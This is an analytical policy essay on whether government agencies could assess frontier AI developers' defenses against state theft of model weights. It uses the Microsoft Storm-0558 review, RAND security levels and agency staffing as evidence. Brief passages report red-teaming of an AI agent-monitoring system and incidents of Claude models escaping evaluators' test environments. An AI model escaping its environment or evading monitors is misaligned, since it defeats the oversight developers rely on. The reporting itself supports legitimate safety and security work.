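Of the two institutes, only Britain's AI Security Institute clearly employs many machine-learning engineers. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has hired from leading developers. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining to lead its research. Its engineers built Inspect, a widely used open-source program for testing models. They also have access to large public computing clusters for their experiments, which gives them useful experience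 of using such clusters but not of running them.

In November 2024, the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and whether users could get around its safeguards. They did not evaluate Anthropic's network.

The NCSC is the closest British equivalent of the NSA's cybersecurity side. Through GCHQ it can draw on intelligence about foreign hackers, and it published principles for securing machine-learning systems in 2022. GCHQ employs data scientists, but outsiders can't tell how many of them have worked on large training clusters. Under its CHECK scheme, the NCSC approves private companies to test government networks and other important systems. A similar scheme for AI developers could provide more assessors than the NCSC could employ itself, but the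 NCSC would first have to write a qualification covering machine-learning infrastructure.

The NPSA's advisers resemble CISA's site advisers, but they can draw on MI5, which investigates foreign spies in Britain and so knows how they approach employees. In the sample assessment, this was one of the hardest things for a private company to judge. The NPSA and the NCSC jointly publish Secure Innovation, guidance for young technology companies on risks from hostile states, including those involving investors, suppliers and travel abroad. It is more useful to a startup that has never thought about espionage than to a developer with a security team of 100.

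British guidance on weights is fairly general. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the NCSC, CISA and agencies from other countries issued in November 2023, warns that an attacker could obtain a model's weights directly or reconstruct its functions by sending it many questions. To prevent direct access, it recommends standard cybersecurity practices. It also recommends publishing cryptographic fingerprints of model files, which would let users detect changes to a file but wouldn't prevent copying. The hypothetical developer couldn't use this advice to work out whether its limit of 1 megabit a second was too high.

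*Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a British government paper for the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, included a section on protecting model weights, and several companies published their own policies in response. At the 2024 Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted together, 16 companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. In 2025, Britain signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that include cooperation with the institute on AI's capabilities and risks. All of these commitments are voluntary, and they don't give British officials a right to inspect developers' systems.

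These public documents do not show whether any of the three bodies has privately assessed a frontier developer's defenses. Both the company and the government would have reasons to keep such an assessment confidential.

British assessors could do less because most leading developers keep their main operations in the United States. The NPSA could survey Google DeepMind's offices and advise its staff, since the company has its headquarters in London. An American company might hesitate to show even a friendly foreign intelligence agency where its weights are. The British institute's early access to models could also become less certain. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

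### Joining an institute to an intelligence agency

The institutes and the intelligence agencies each seem to have expertise the other lacks, so an obvious proposal is to form joint teams. A joint team would understand both the attacker and machine-learning infrastructure, but it could still lack access and independence.

Under the sample assessment's illustrative figures, an NSA team without anyone who had run a training cluster would be wrong in 67 percent of its clean reports. If CAISI lent it an engineer who understood storage, serving software and outbound traffic but not chips, the team would cover eight of the ten questions, and 44 percent of its clean reports would be wrong. With a hardware specialist as well, it could cover all ten. If it still missed a tenth of the flaws, as even a strong assessor might, 29 percent of its clean reports would be wrong.

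That gain depends on the members being able to talk to each other, including about secret warnings that an engineer without a clearance can't hear. Both countries have started on this. CAISI has its interagency taskforce and classified testing, and it wrote the October practices with the NSA. In 2024 Britain announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research, whose partners include GCHQ, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute. But a joint inspection is harder than joint research or guidance, because the team has to agree on whether a real company has failed.

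Merging the two kinds of expertise doesn't by itself provide any more access to a developer's systems. The agreements with CAISI are voluntary, and the access NIST describes is to models. Some companies might let a civilian institute inspect their networks but refuse the NSA, which would be an argument for having the institute lead. But a company that now talks freely to CAISI might become more guarded if it thought that everything it said would reach the Pentagon. Anthropic, which is in court against the Defense Department, would have particular reason to worry. A careless merger could therefore reduce the access the institute already has.

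The institutes' other weakness is their limited independence. An institute that wants early access to a company's next model has a reason not to anger that company, as does the NSA. CAISI is also the industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research, so it benefits from good relations with the companies. It has no permanent legal standing, as SecureWorld noted, and the removal of its director after four days shows how easily politics can affect it. The British institute belongs to a department that also tries to attract investment from AI companies. Adding an intelligence agency wouldn't remove these pressures.

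A separate team for defense assessments would help with some of this. It could borrow engineers from the institute and operators from the intelligence agency, but report to someone who isn't responsible for early access to models or for their use. The team would still need the company's permission or a law requiring the company to let it in.

The US government could test the arrangement on any copies of weights it holds. CISA can already search civilian federal networks without the agencies' permission, so no developer would have to consent to a test of its own network. If CAISI held a model on a Commerce Department network, CISA's red team could try to extract a dummy file of the same size, with advice from CAISI's engineers and an NSA operator. A test site is smaller and simpler than a training cluster, so success there wouldn't prove that the team could assess OpenAI. But the team would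 practice working together, and developers would learn whether their models were secure on government networks.

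## The US review board's examination of Microsoft after a Chinese intrusion

The US government has already used a team to judge how well a technology company defended itself against a foreign state. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021, combined officials from the NSA, CISA and other agencies with private security experts. In 2023 and 2024 it examined Microsoft, after hackers linked to China had obtained one of the company's cryptographic keys.

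### What the attackers took

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) lists Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China among the victims. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

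When a person logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, so it could make its own tokens and didn't need anyone's password. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made business and government email accept it too. Together, the key and the flaw let the group open almost any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

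Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion when the State Department detected it on June 15, through an alert that the department's own security staff had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license.

### How far a signing key resembles model weights

A signing key and a set of model weights are both small compared with everything else a company stores, and a single stolen copy of either can do enormous damage. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not know about the theft. The table compares Microsoft's key with the 1-terabyte model in the sample assessment.

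| | Signing key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2 kilobytes for a common type | 1 terabyte, or 500 million times as much |
| Daily use | A sealed device can sign tokens without releasing the key | Chips must hold the weights in memory to answer customers |
| What a thief does with a copy | Presents forged tokens to the owner's systems | Runs the model on other machines |
| What the owner can do afterward | Cancel the key and issue a new one | Nothing that disables the copy |

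Model weights are far larger than a signing key, which helps the AI developer. At the 13 kilobits a second that RAND's suggested SL4 limit would allow for this model, sending out the full weights would take about 20 years, but sending out a signing key would take little more than a second. A limit on outbound data is therefore almost useless for protecting keys, and the Microsoft review provides no evidence that the board's members could have assessed such a limit.

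The other differences help the cloud company. Microsoft canceled the key in late June and almost immediately saw the group try phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. The canceled key also helped investigators, because any new token signed with it had to come from the attackers. An AI developer can't cancel stolen weights. Its customers are also unlikely to alert it to the theft, since a thief can run the stolen model without touching the developer's servers. An assessor therefore has to judge whether the developer would notice its weights being copied, as Microsoft failed to do with its key.

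### How the board worked

The homeland security secretary announced the review on August 11, 2023, and the board dated its report March 20, 2024. Of the twelve members who took part, eight were federal officials, including the NSA's director of cybersecurity and senior officials from CISA and the FBI. The other four worked at a think tank, a bank, Verizon and the nonprofit Center for Internet Security.

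Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023), the board could only advise, and it had $3.2 million in funding and seven full-time staff. Private members served without pay, and all members could see classified information. The board needed written consent from whoever controlled non-public information before including it in a public report.

The board spoke with 20 organizations, including Microsoft, the State and Commerce departments, Britain's NCSC, several security firms, and Microsoft's cloud rivals Amazon, Google and Oracle. According to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), the board had no subpoena power, so all of them took part voluntarily. The board thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation. But when members asked about the company's plans to correct a public statement, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose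 privileged legal information.

The board essentially conducted a design review through briefings and written answers. It did not report testing Microsoft's systems or reading its code, and most of its facts about how those systems worked came from the company. During the original investigation, CISA imitated the way the attackers extracted email, using tokens it generated itself because it didn't have the stolen key. It concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the premium log.

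### What the board found

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, citing specific technical failures. Microsoft had replaced its consumer signing keys manually and infrequently, and had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. But it stopped replacing the keys altogether that year, after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no automatic warning about old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

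The flaw that let the key open business accounts can also be traced to software that Microsoft had not adequately updated. At customers' request, the company had created a shared service listing the active keys for its consumer and business systems, and the software needed to tell the two kinds of key apart.

The board then compared Microsoft with its rivals. Google used tokens recorded in a database wherever possible, so it could check that it had issued them. Amazon and Oracle gave customers their own keys, so one stolen key would expose much less. Each of the main protections the board recommended was already used by at least one large provider, which made it hard to argue that they were impractical. However, the board's evidence about the rivals came largely from the rivals themselves.

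Nobody could tell the board how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key when it was created and that the attackers had a quantum computer able to break encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file saved when a program fails, which was accessible from an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft soon realized it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but did not correct the public statement until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions.

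Microsoft lacked the logs to determine how the attackers had obtained the key. It knew that the same group had entered its corporate network in 2021 through the device of an engineer from a company it had bought, but it had no direct evidence linking that intrusion to the stolen key. The board also could not rule out that the attackers had taken other keys.

The board could still find the defenses inadequate, because that only required showing that important protections were missing. A finding that they were adequate would have been much harder to support, because an assessor would have to consider every plausible route to the secret. Neither Microsoft nor the board could identify the route even after they knew someone had used one.

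### Recommendations and what they offer an AI developer

The board made 25 recommendations. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms, and it wanted the company to consider delaying new features until it had made substantial improvements. It also recommended that cloud providers in general replace keys automatically and often, perhaps monthly, store them in isolated systems, and log all access to them. It said providers should keep these logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

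Isolated storage and long-lived logs would also help protect model weights. If a developer discovered a stolen copy two years after training, it would need records going back that far to find out who had read the file. Replacing the weights frequently would help much less, because an old model stays useful to a thief after the developer releases a new one.

The board also found that federal compliance rules did not consistently require sound key management. Meeting a checklist such as FedRAMP High, the federal cloud standard, may therefore not be enough to protect model weights. The board recommended that the FedRAMP program be able to call in federal security experts for special reviews of important services.

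Another recommendation would have given CISA a regular role in checking defenses before a theft. Each year, the agency would confirm with major cloud providers which of the recommended practices they used and publish the results, including any company's refusal to answer.

Joyce, who had represented the NSA on the board, reported in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) significant efforts by Microsoft to replace outdated technology and improve basic security. But Microsoft had announced its main security program in November 2023, months before the board's report appeared, so the board doesn't deserve all the credit.

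### What the case proves about competence

The review is good evidence that a government-led team can judge in technical detail how well a large company defends itself against a state. Its members explained which of Microsoft's protections had failed, how those failures combined, and what other companies did differently.

The board also had the advantage of hindsight. It knew that Microsoft had at least one serious flaw, so there was no chance it would wrongly clear the company. The case therefore can't show how often such a team would miss a flaw that no one had yet exploited.

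An ordinary cyber assessor visiting Microsoft in 2022, before the intrusion, might have found part of the problem by asking for the age of every working signing key. One was six years old and past its planned retirement. The flaw that let the key open government email would have been much harder to find, because Microsoft did not know about it.

Much of the expertise came from outside the government. Google reported that at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 was linked to the group behind a 2009 attack on Google's systems, and explained how it had redesigned its defenses afterward. Ten days after Microsoft's first announcement, the cloud security company Wiz concluded that the stolen key could affect many more kinds of application than Microsoft had indicated.

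A similar board could examine an AI developer, but it would need different members. None of the twelve on the Microsoft review held a job that mainly involved building or running AI training clusters. The board would also need to learn how other frontier developers protect their weights, and OpenAI, for example, might not want to describe its defenses in a review of Anthropic.

Microsoft's cooperation may also be hard to repeat. The intrusion was already public, and the victims included government customers whose trust the company needed to regain. A developer with no known theft would have less reason to answer months of questions. Wheeler (2024) told senators in *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board* that the board should be the critical defense against China and Russia but did not yet have the power to fill that role.

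### Conflicts of interest

Representative Andrew Garbarino, then chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, objected to the board's use of part-time members from industry. In a letter quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board’s Efficacy* (2025), he argued that such members could end up investigating their employers' competitors, and that they might seek favor with CISA's director, who appointed them. He argued that companies might then refuse to share information. Garbarino opposed giving the board subpoena power while these concerns remained.

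The board had rules against conflicts of interest. CISA said that members had to disclose their finances and that career ethics lawyers would decide whether someone should withdraw from a review involving an employer or a competitor. Heather Adkins of Google was one of the board's leaders in April 2023 (Friedman, 2023, *Cyber Safety Review Board leaders discuss progress, next steps*), but she is not on the list of members who took part in the Microsoft review. Her absence would be consistent with the rules, although the board did not explain it.

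The deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, did take part. Industrial Cyber's *DHS, CISA announce changes to Cyber Safety Review Board membership* identifies him as a co-founder and former chief technology officer of CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software. His past role doesn't show that he was biased, and Microsoft supplied most of the facts behind the findings. But Garbarino's complaint that outsiders could not see how the board handled withdrawals is fair. Publishing each decision would have been an easy improvement.

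Government members can have conflicts of interest too. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that the board should be independent of both industry and government interests. In the Microsoft case, CISA, the FBI and the NSA had officials on the board and also gave it evidence. CISA and the FBI had helped respond to the intrusion, so their representatives were partly reviewing their own agencies' work.

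### The dismissal and the proposed replacements

In February 2024, DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* argued that the board needed protection from changes of government. The Trump administration dismissed its members on January 20, 2025. CyberScoop's *Removal of Cyber Safety Review Board members sparks alarm from cyber pros* reported that the acting homeland security secretary had ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, citing the misuse of resources.

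The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had hacked American telecommunications companies. That review ended unfinished, but it could have provided a second example of the board judging companies' defenses against a state. Representative Mark Green, then chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, defended the new administration's right to choose the board's members or decide whether the board was the best way to examine intrusions. In May 2025, four senators urged the department to re-establish the board, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025).

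The board was still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA all suffered serious outages within days of each other. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reported that the department had announced no new members and that the affected organizations were largely investigating themselves. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, called the old board imperfect but valuable and regretted that nothing similar existed to examine the failures.

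Members of Congress have proposed two successors to the review board. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board, with subpoena power, that would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies (Johnson 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced a bipartisan bill that would create an investigations board within CISA (DiMolfetta 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

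Both bills went to committee, and Hanson noted that any bill not passed before January 3, 2027 would have to start over. With subpoena power, a new board would depend less on companies' goodwill.

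## The disputed RAND reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, which is meant to stop criminal groups but not foreign intelligence services. Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the reviews without access to its internal systems. RAND created the scale and has interviewed national security staff about how states attack, so few outside bodies should be better qualified to apply it. If Anthropic is right, the ratings reflect what a well-qualified assessor can conclude without internal access.

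### The ratings and the experts

The ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal. His article doesn't describe how or when the reviewers worked, and it was Anthropic that identified them as RAND, in its reply. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

The evidence sounded firmer as other outlets repeated the story. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) described new assessments conducted "at" the two companies, which suggests that the reviewers had been inside. The summary above Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) put both companies below the "required" level 3, although RAND's scale is voluntary and the two sources had said the companies might be at level 3.

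Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what it takes to stop China. Faisal says she studied both companies' security practices, but doesn't say what she examined or whether she took part in the reviews. According to Mehta, she wanted the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen also thought the companies would benefit from the government's classified threat assessments and expertise.

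Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had also worked at the NSA, criticized the companies for spending too little on security given how seriously they describe the risks. She thought they should "frankly be required to do a lot more", but she was judging their effort and did not rate their security. She is not completely independent on the scale, because RAND thanked her among the experts who contributed to its 2024 report.

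RAND also thanked Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer. That would make it awkward for Anthropic to dismiss the scale itself, and according to Faisal, the company objected only to how RAND had applied it.

### Anthropic's August statement

Anthropic had already conceded much of the point in a 186-page risk report published in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, the report's appendix on weight security lists cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies as the attackers that the company's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop. The protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use novel "zero-day chains", which are series of unknown software flaws that together open a way in. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such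 attackers.

"Out of scope" describes what the protections are designed for, and a system can be stronger than its design target. But Anthropic also admitted that it doesn't meet the higher standard. This admission is better evidence than the leaked ratings because it comes from people with full access who had a commercial reason to claim the opposite. The remark about other developers is weaker evidence because Anthropic can't inspect OpenAI's or Google's networks. It was judging them from outside, as it complained RAND had done.

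The attackers Anthropic plans for roughly match RAND's third class. RAND also puts insiders in that class, but Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, which might put the company slightly below level 3. Anthropic and its reviewers therefore seem to disagree at most about whether it has fully reached level 3, a difference that hardly matters to a foreign intelligence service deciding whether to attempt a theft.

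Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others. Models are improving faster than defenses, which helps attackers. As Anthropic makes distillation harder and vets its customers more carefully, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, and a list of programs allowed to run. This is useful, but an assessor can't do much with it. In the sample assessment, the limit on outbound traffic was nearly 80 times too high, which an assessor could discover only by knowing the limit. Anthropic doesn't publish its own limit. It also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so a reader can't tell whether the outbound limit has an exception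 for bulk transfers.

Redactions keep such details from thieves, but they may hinder an outside reviewer more than a foreign state. Anthropic says in its public *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that all full-time employees can read the unredacted version. A foreign service that recruited one of them could read passages that RAND could not.

### OpenAI's public record

In early December, OpenAI had made no equally direct statement about state attackers that was publicly known. The closest was its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, attacksurfaceai points out that OpenAI accepts in the framework that models used only inside the company may need more security than released ones, which seems to be unusual among such policies. This doesn't show how good OpenAI's present defenses are.

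SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and better vetting of staff. The company reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. Vetting could make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to place or recruit an employee, but it doesn't prevent competitors from training models on ChatGPT's answers.

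More direct evidence came in September 2026, when CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that three researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. Breaking into a company doesn't necessarily give access to its weights. But if their route had led to the weights, OpenAI would clearly have been below level 3, because three people with a commercial AI model have far fewer resources than the ten professionals in RAND's third class.

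OpenAI's lack of an admission is not evidence that its security is better or worse than Anthropic's. A reviewer who relied mainly on published weaknesses would tend to rate the more candid company lower, and companies would soon learn to publish less.

### What outsiders can infer

Reviewers can reach some conclusions without a visit. For example, a reviewer could be fairly confident from Anthropic's statements alone that it was not at SL5. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for either a completely isolated network or purpose-built secure hardware. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but it had not concentrated on matching physical protection and was still only planning to run finished models in isolated environments.

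Assessors need less access to check the most important part of the reported ratings, that neither company could reliably stop a state from stealing its weights, than to tell whether a company is at SL3 or just below it. The second judgment is much harder to make from outside because it depends on internal details, such as who can copy the weights and how much help the red team had.

Job histories are weaker evidence. An outsider can search staff profiles for the experience with state attackers that RAND's SL4 benchmark requires, and read job advertisements to see which skills a company lacks. The search may miss people, because former intelligence staff often leave out the details of their work. Employing an expert also doesn't show whether the company took the expert's advice. General Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, after leaving the NSA. OpenAI's directors can now consult someone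 who knows how states attack, but an outsider can't tell from his appointment whether the training clusters sensibly limit outbound data.

Interviews can reveal more about a developer's internal defenses. The speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* had worked on Anthropic's security team and so had seen its defenses directly. But such knowledge goes out of date, and former employees may not be free to share the most useful details.

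Secondhand accounts need more caution. The Washington Times (2024) reported a story that an insider had told Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI. A security official at an unnamed AI company reportedly wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's work. If the story is accurate, the official's reasoning was poor, since a state could use a stolen model secretly. But the story passed through at least two people before it reached the newspaper, and it concerned only one official.

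TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covered a later report by the Harris brothers. The brothers warned that attackers could steal models from the leading existing data centers, and probably from the Stargate sites then under construction for OpenAI. Edouard Harris feared that companies might be unable to add adequate security to dozens of sites after building them. The brothers circulated the full report inside the White House and prepared a redacted version for the public. Officials could therefore examine more of the evidence than the public could, but they would still have needed their own experts to judge it.

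### Why a failing grade needs less evidence

The Microsoft review showed that reviewers can fail a company over one important gap. But to clear a company, they must rule out every plausible way to steal its model weights, most of which outsiders can't see.

It can be much easier for outsiders to show that a company falls short of SL3 than to confirm that it meets it. Suppose, for illustration, that SL3 required 40 controls and outsiders could check ten of them. If a company lacked five of the 40 at random, outsiders would have a 78 percent chance of spotting at least one gap. Now suppose that all ten visible controls are in place and that each of the other 30 has a 95 percent chance of being in place. If those chances are independent, the company has only a 21 percent chance of having all 40.

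Anthropic could fairly object that outsiders also miss strengths. A reviewer might see that a company serves its model from many cloud regions and conclude that it keeps too many copies. The company would still fall short of RAND's benchmark, but the extra copies might add little risk if they were decrypted only inside well-protected chips. An outsider's claim that a company's defenses are weak is therefore strongest when the company confirms the gap, as Anthropic did in August, or when someone demonstrates an attack.

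Access doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In February 2026, Anthropic rated one of its misuse risks as very low. It later discovered that outside vendors' workers, who rated its models' answers, had been using the models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. According to rud.is, this lasted almost a year and involved about 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the logging of what they would have caught. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic raised its February rating to low and admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

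Anthropic's staff had access to everything and still missed a problem on a system they hadn't thought to include. An assessor of weight security could make the same mistake, although this failure didn't involve theft of the weights. An outside tip revealed a second incident on the same platforms. Contractors had obtained a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, but they did not reach the weights.

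### Who gets inside, and who pays

Several kinds of assessors already have inside access to parts of these companies, most of them at a company's invitation. Few publish enough for outsiders to check their conclusions.

| Assessor | What the assessor sees or tests | What becomes public | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firms | Evidence that stated controls exist and work | Usually a certificate or short summary | The developer |
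| Private red teams | Live systems, within agreed limits | Usually little or nothing | The developer |
| Bug bounty hunters | Systems and safeguards that the developer opens to them | Some individual flaws | The developer, for each accepted flaw |
| Internal red teams | Whatever management allows | Selected results | The developer |
| METR | Models, monitoring and some unpublished text | Reviews and selected findings | Mainly donors |
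| Government testing institutes | Models, their filters and some training data | Selected findings | Taxpayers |

The most routine reviews are SOC 2 audits, in which an accounting firm checks the controls a company has described against general criteria. Both companies advertise their SOC 2 reports, and customers can usually read them in full if they agree to keep them confidential. A bank can reasonably use a SOC 2 report to check that a supplier manages passwords properly, but the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a foreign intelligence service could get past the supplier's controls.

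Private red teams come closer to what RAND recommends. In 2025 OpenAI announced that the security firm SpecterOps would simulate attacks on its office, cloud and production systems. A good team could find out whether someone with an ordinary employee's laptop can reach the servers that hold the weights. But the announcement contained no results, and an outsider can't tell whether the testers received the code and credentials that SL3 requires. A client that can choose the testers, limit the test and keep the findings private has a lot of influence over what others learn.

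Bug bounties reach many more testers. Anthropic runs its programs through HackerOne, covering both security flaws and weaknesses in the filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI raised its top reward to $100,000 in 2025, which may be enough to interest an honest researcher but is far less than the weights are worth to a thief.

Internal red teams can be very good at the tasks companies give them. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared it with the best human entries from a bug bounty. The system matched or beat people in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the bounty took weeks to months. Based on these results, Anthropic marked its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" as complete. The comparison didn't test whether anyone could steal the weights, so an assessor shouldn't count it toward the company's rating on RAND's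 scale.

METR is more financially independent because it relies mainly on donations and doesn't charge developers for evaluations. In early 2026, according to rud.is, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This is the clearest public example of how access helps evaluators, since an outsider reading about the monitoring could not have found those flaws. But the exercise covered only one part of Anthropic's defenses, and monitoring agents for misbehavior differs from protecting weights against spies.

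The government institutes don't depend on the companies' money either. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have given American and British testers access to models, filters and training data. In these publicly known examples, the developer pays nearly everyone who tests its real network, and the assessors it doesn't pay have mainly tested models and the systems that monitor them.

A reviewer who sees the redacted passages could at least tell the public whether they contain anything important. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of Anthropic's models acting against their developers' wishes, together with an independent review by METR. Anthropic (2025) had given METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. The same arrangement would work for the six hidden caveats on weight security, provided the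 reviewer understood state attackers and training clusters.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

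Giving outside evaluators access also creates risks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three of the escapes developers disclosed in the summer of 2026, Claude models had been working in or with an outside evaluator's test environment. An evaluator that held a copy of the weights, or a detailed plan of a developer's defenses, would itself be a target for foreign spies, so someone would have to assess its security too.

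## Whether agencies can hire and keep the people needed

Assessing five frontier developers would require a team of roughly 20 to 50 people. That is small by government standards, given that CISA alone has lost almost 1,000 people since January 2025. But the team would be hard to staff because about a third of its members would have to be engineers of a kind the government rarely employs.

### How large a team

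Suppose a team has ten members: four machine-learning infrastructure engineers (two with hardware experience), two network testers, two intelligence operators, a site adviser and a leader. This roughly matches the mix of skills in the sample assessment. CISA's SILENTSHIELD exercise took eight months, so a full test of a developer might take as long. After leave and training, a team has about ten working months a year. The last column of the table adds 25% for managers, lawyers and people who handle classified records.

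| Plan | Team-months a year | Teams | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, a three-month review every year | 15 | 1.5 | 19 |
| Five developers, a full test every two years | 20 | 2 | 25 |
| Five developers, a full test every year | 40 | 4 | 50 |
| Ten developers, a full test every year | 80 | 8 | 100 |

The length of a test is the weakest assumption, because SILENTSHIELD involved one federal agency and no training cluster. Even if a full test took a year, testing five developers would take only six teams, or 75 people.

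The 50-person plan calls for 16 infrastructure engineers, eight of them with hardware experience, as well as eight network testers, eight intelligence operators and four site advisers. The government already employs people in the last three jobs, so the main difficulty is hiring the engineers.

If a quarter of the 50-person team left each year, the agency would have to recruit 12 or 13 replacements annually. If each waited eight months for a security clearance, about eight recruits would be waiting at any time.

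### What the agencies have left

CISA has lost about a third of its staff, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). In September 2026 it had about 250 recruits waiting for clearances, and the homeland security secretary had promised to refill about 600 jobs. Fifty people would be a fifth of those recruits. But the acting director's hiring priorities were CISA's existing divisions and its regional field staff, and he didn't mention machine-learning engineers.

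Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that the administration's proposed 2027 budget would eliminate nearly 900 more positions. An engineer with another offer would have good reason to ask whether the agency job would still exist in a year.

Bhakta (2026) reported in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that the cuts to probationary employees included members of CISA's red teams, which test defenses. SILENTSHIELD is evidence of what CISA could do in 2023, but the agency may not be able to repeat the exercise today.

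Nobody outside CISA seems to know which skills it has lost. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the effects of the cuts. Greig reported that the GAO was still deciding whether to do so. A month later, three House Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to review whether it still has the people, training and certifications it needs (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). The review would cover risks from AI, but that could mean only attacks that use AI, not the protection of model weights.

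The gap in knowledge predates the cuts. The Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog found that the department had not assessed its cybersecurity workforce as the law required (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2019).

Even less is public about the other agencies. The size of the NSA's workforce is secret, though the press reported in 2025 that it planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian jobs that year. NIST gave no staff figure for CAISI in its May announcement. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either body could spare even four infrastructure engineers.

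### A special system for hiring cybersecurity staff

The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, has already tried to solve this kind of problem. In 2014, Congress let it design its own hiring and pay rules for cybersecurity staff, and the department opened the Cybersecurity Talent Management System in November 2021.

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. The talent system replaces it with salaries based on a person's skills and likely effect on the department's work, with no automatic raises for length of service. Federal regulations allow the department to add a supplement in expensive labor markets. It can also offer a recruit a bonus of up to 20 percent of salary, and a current employee a bonus of up to 50 percent with the secretary's approval, subject to a limit on total pay.

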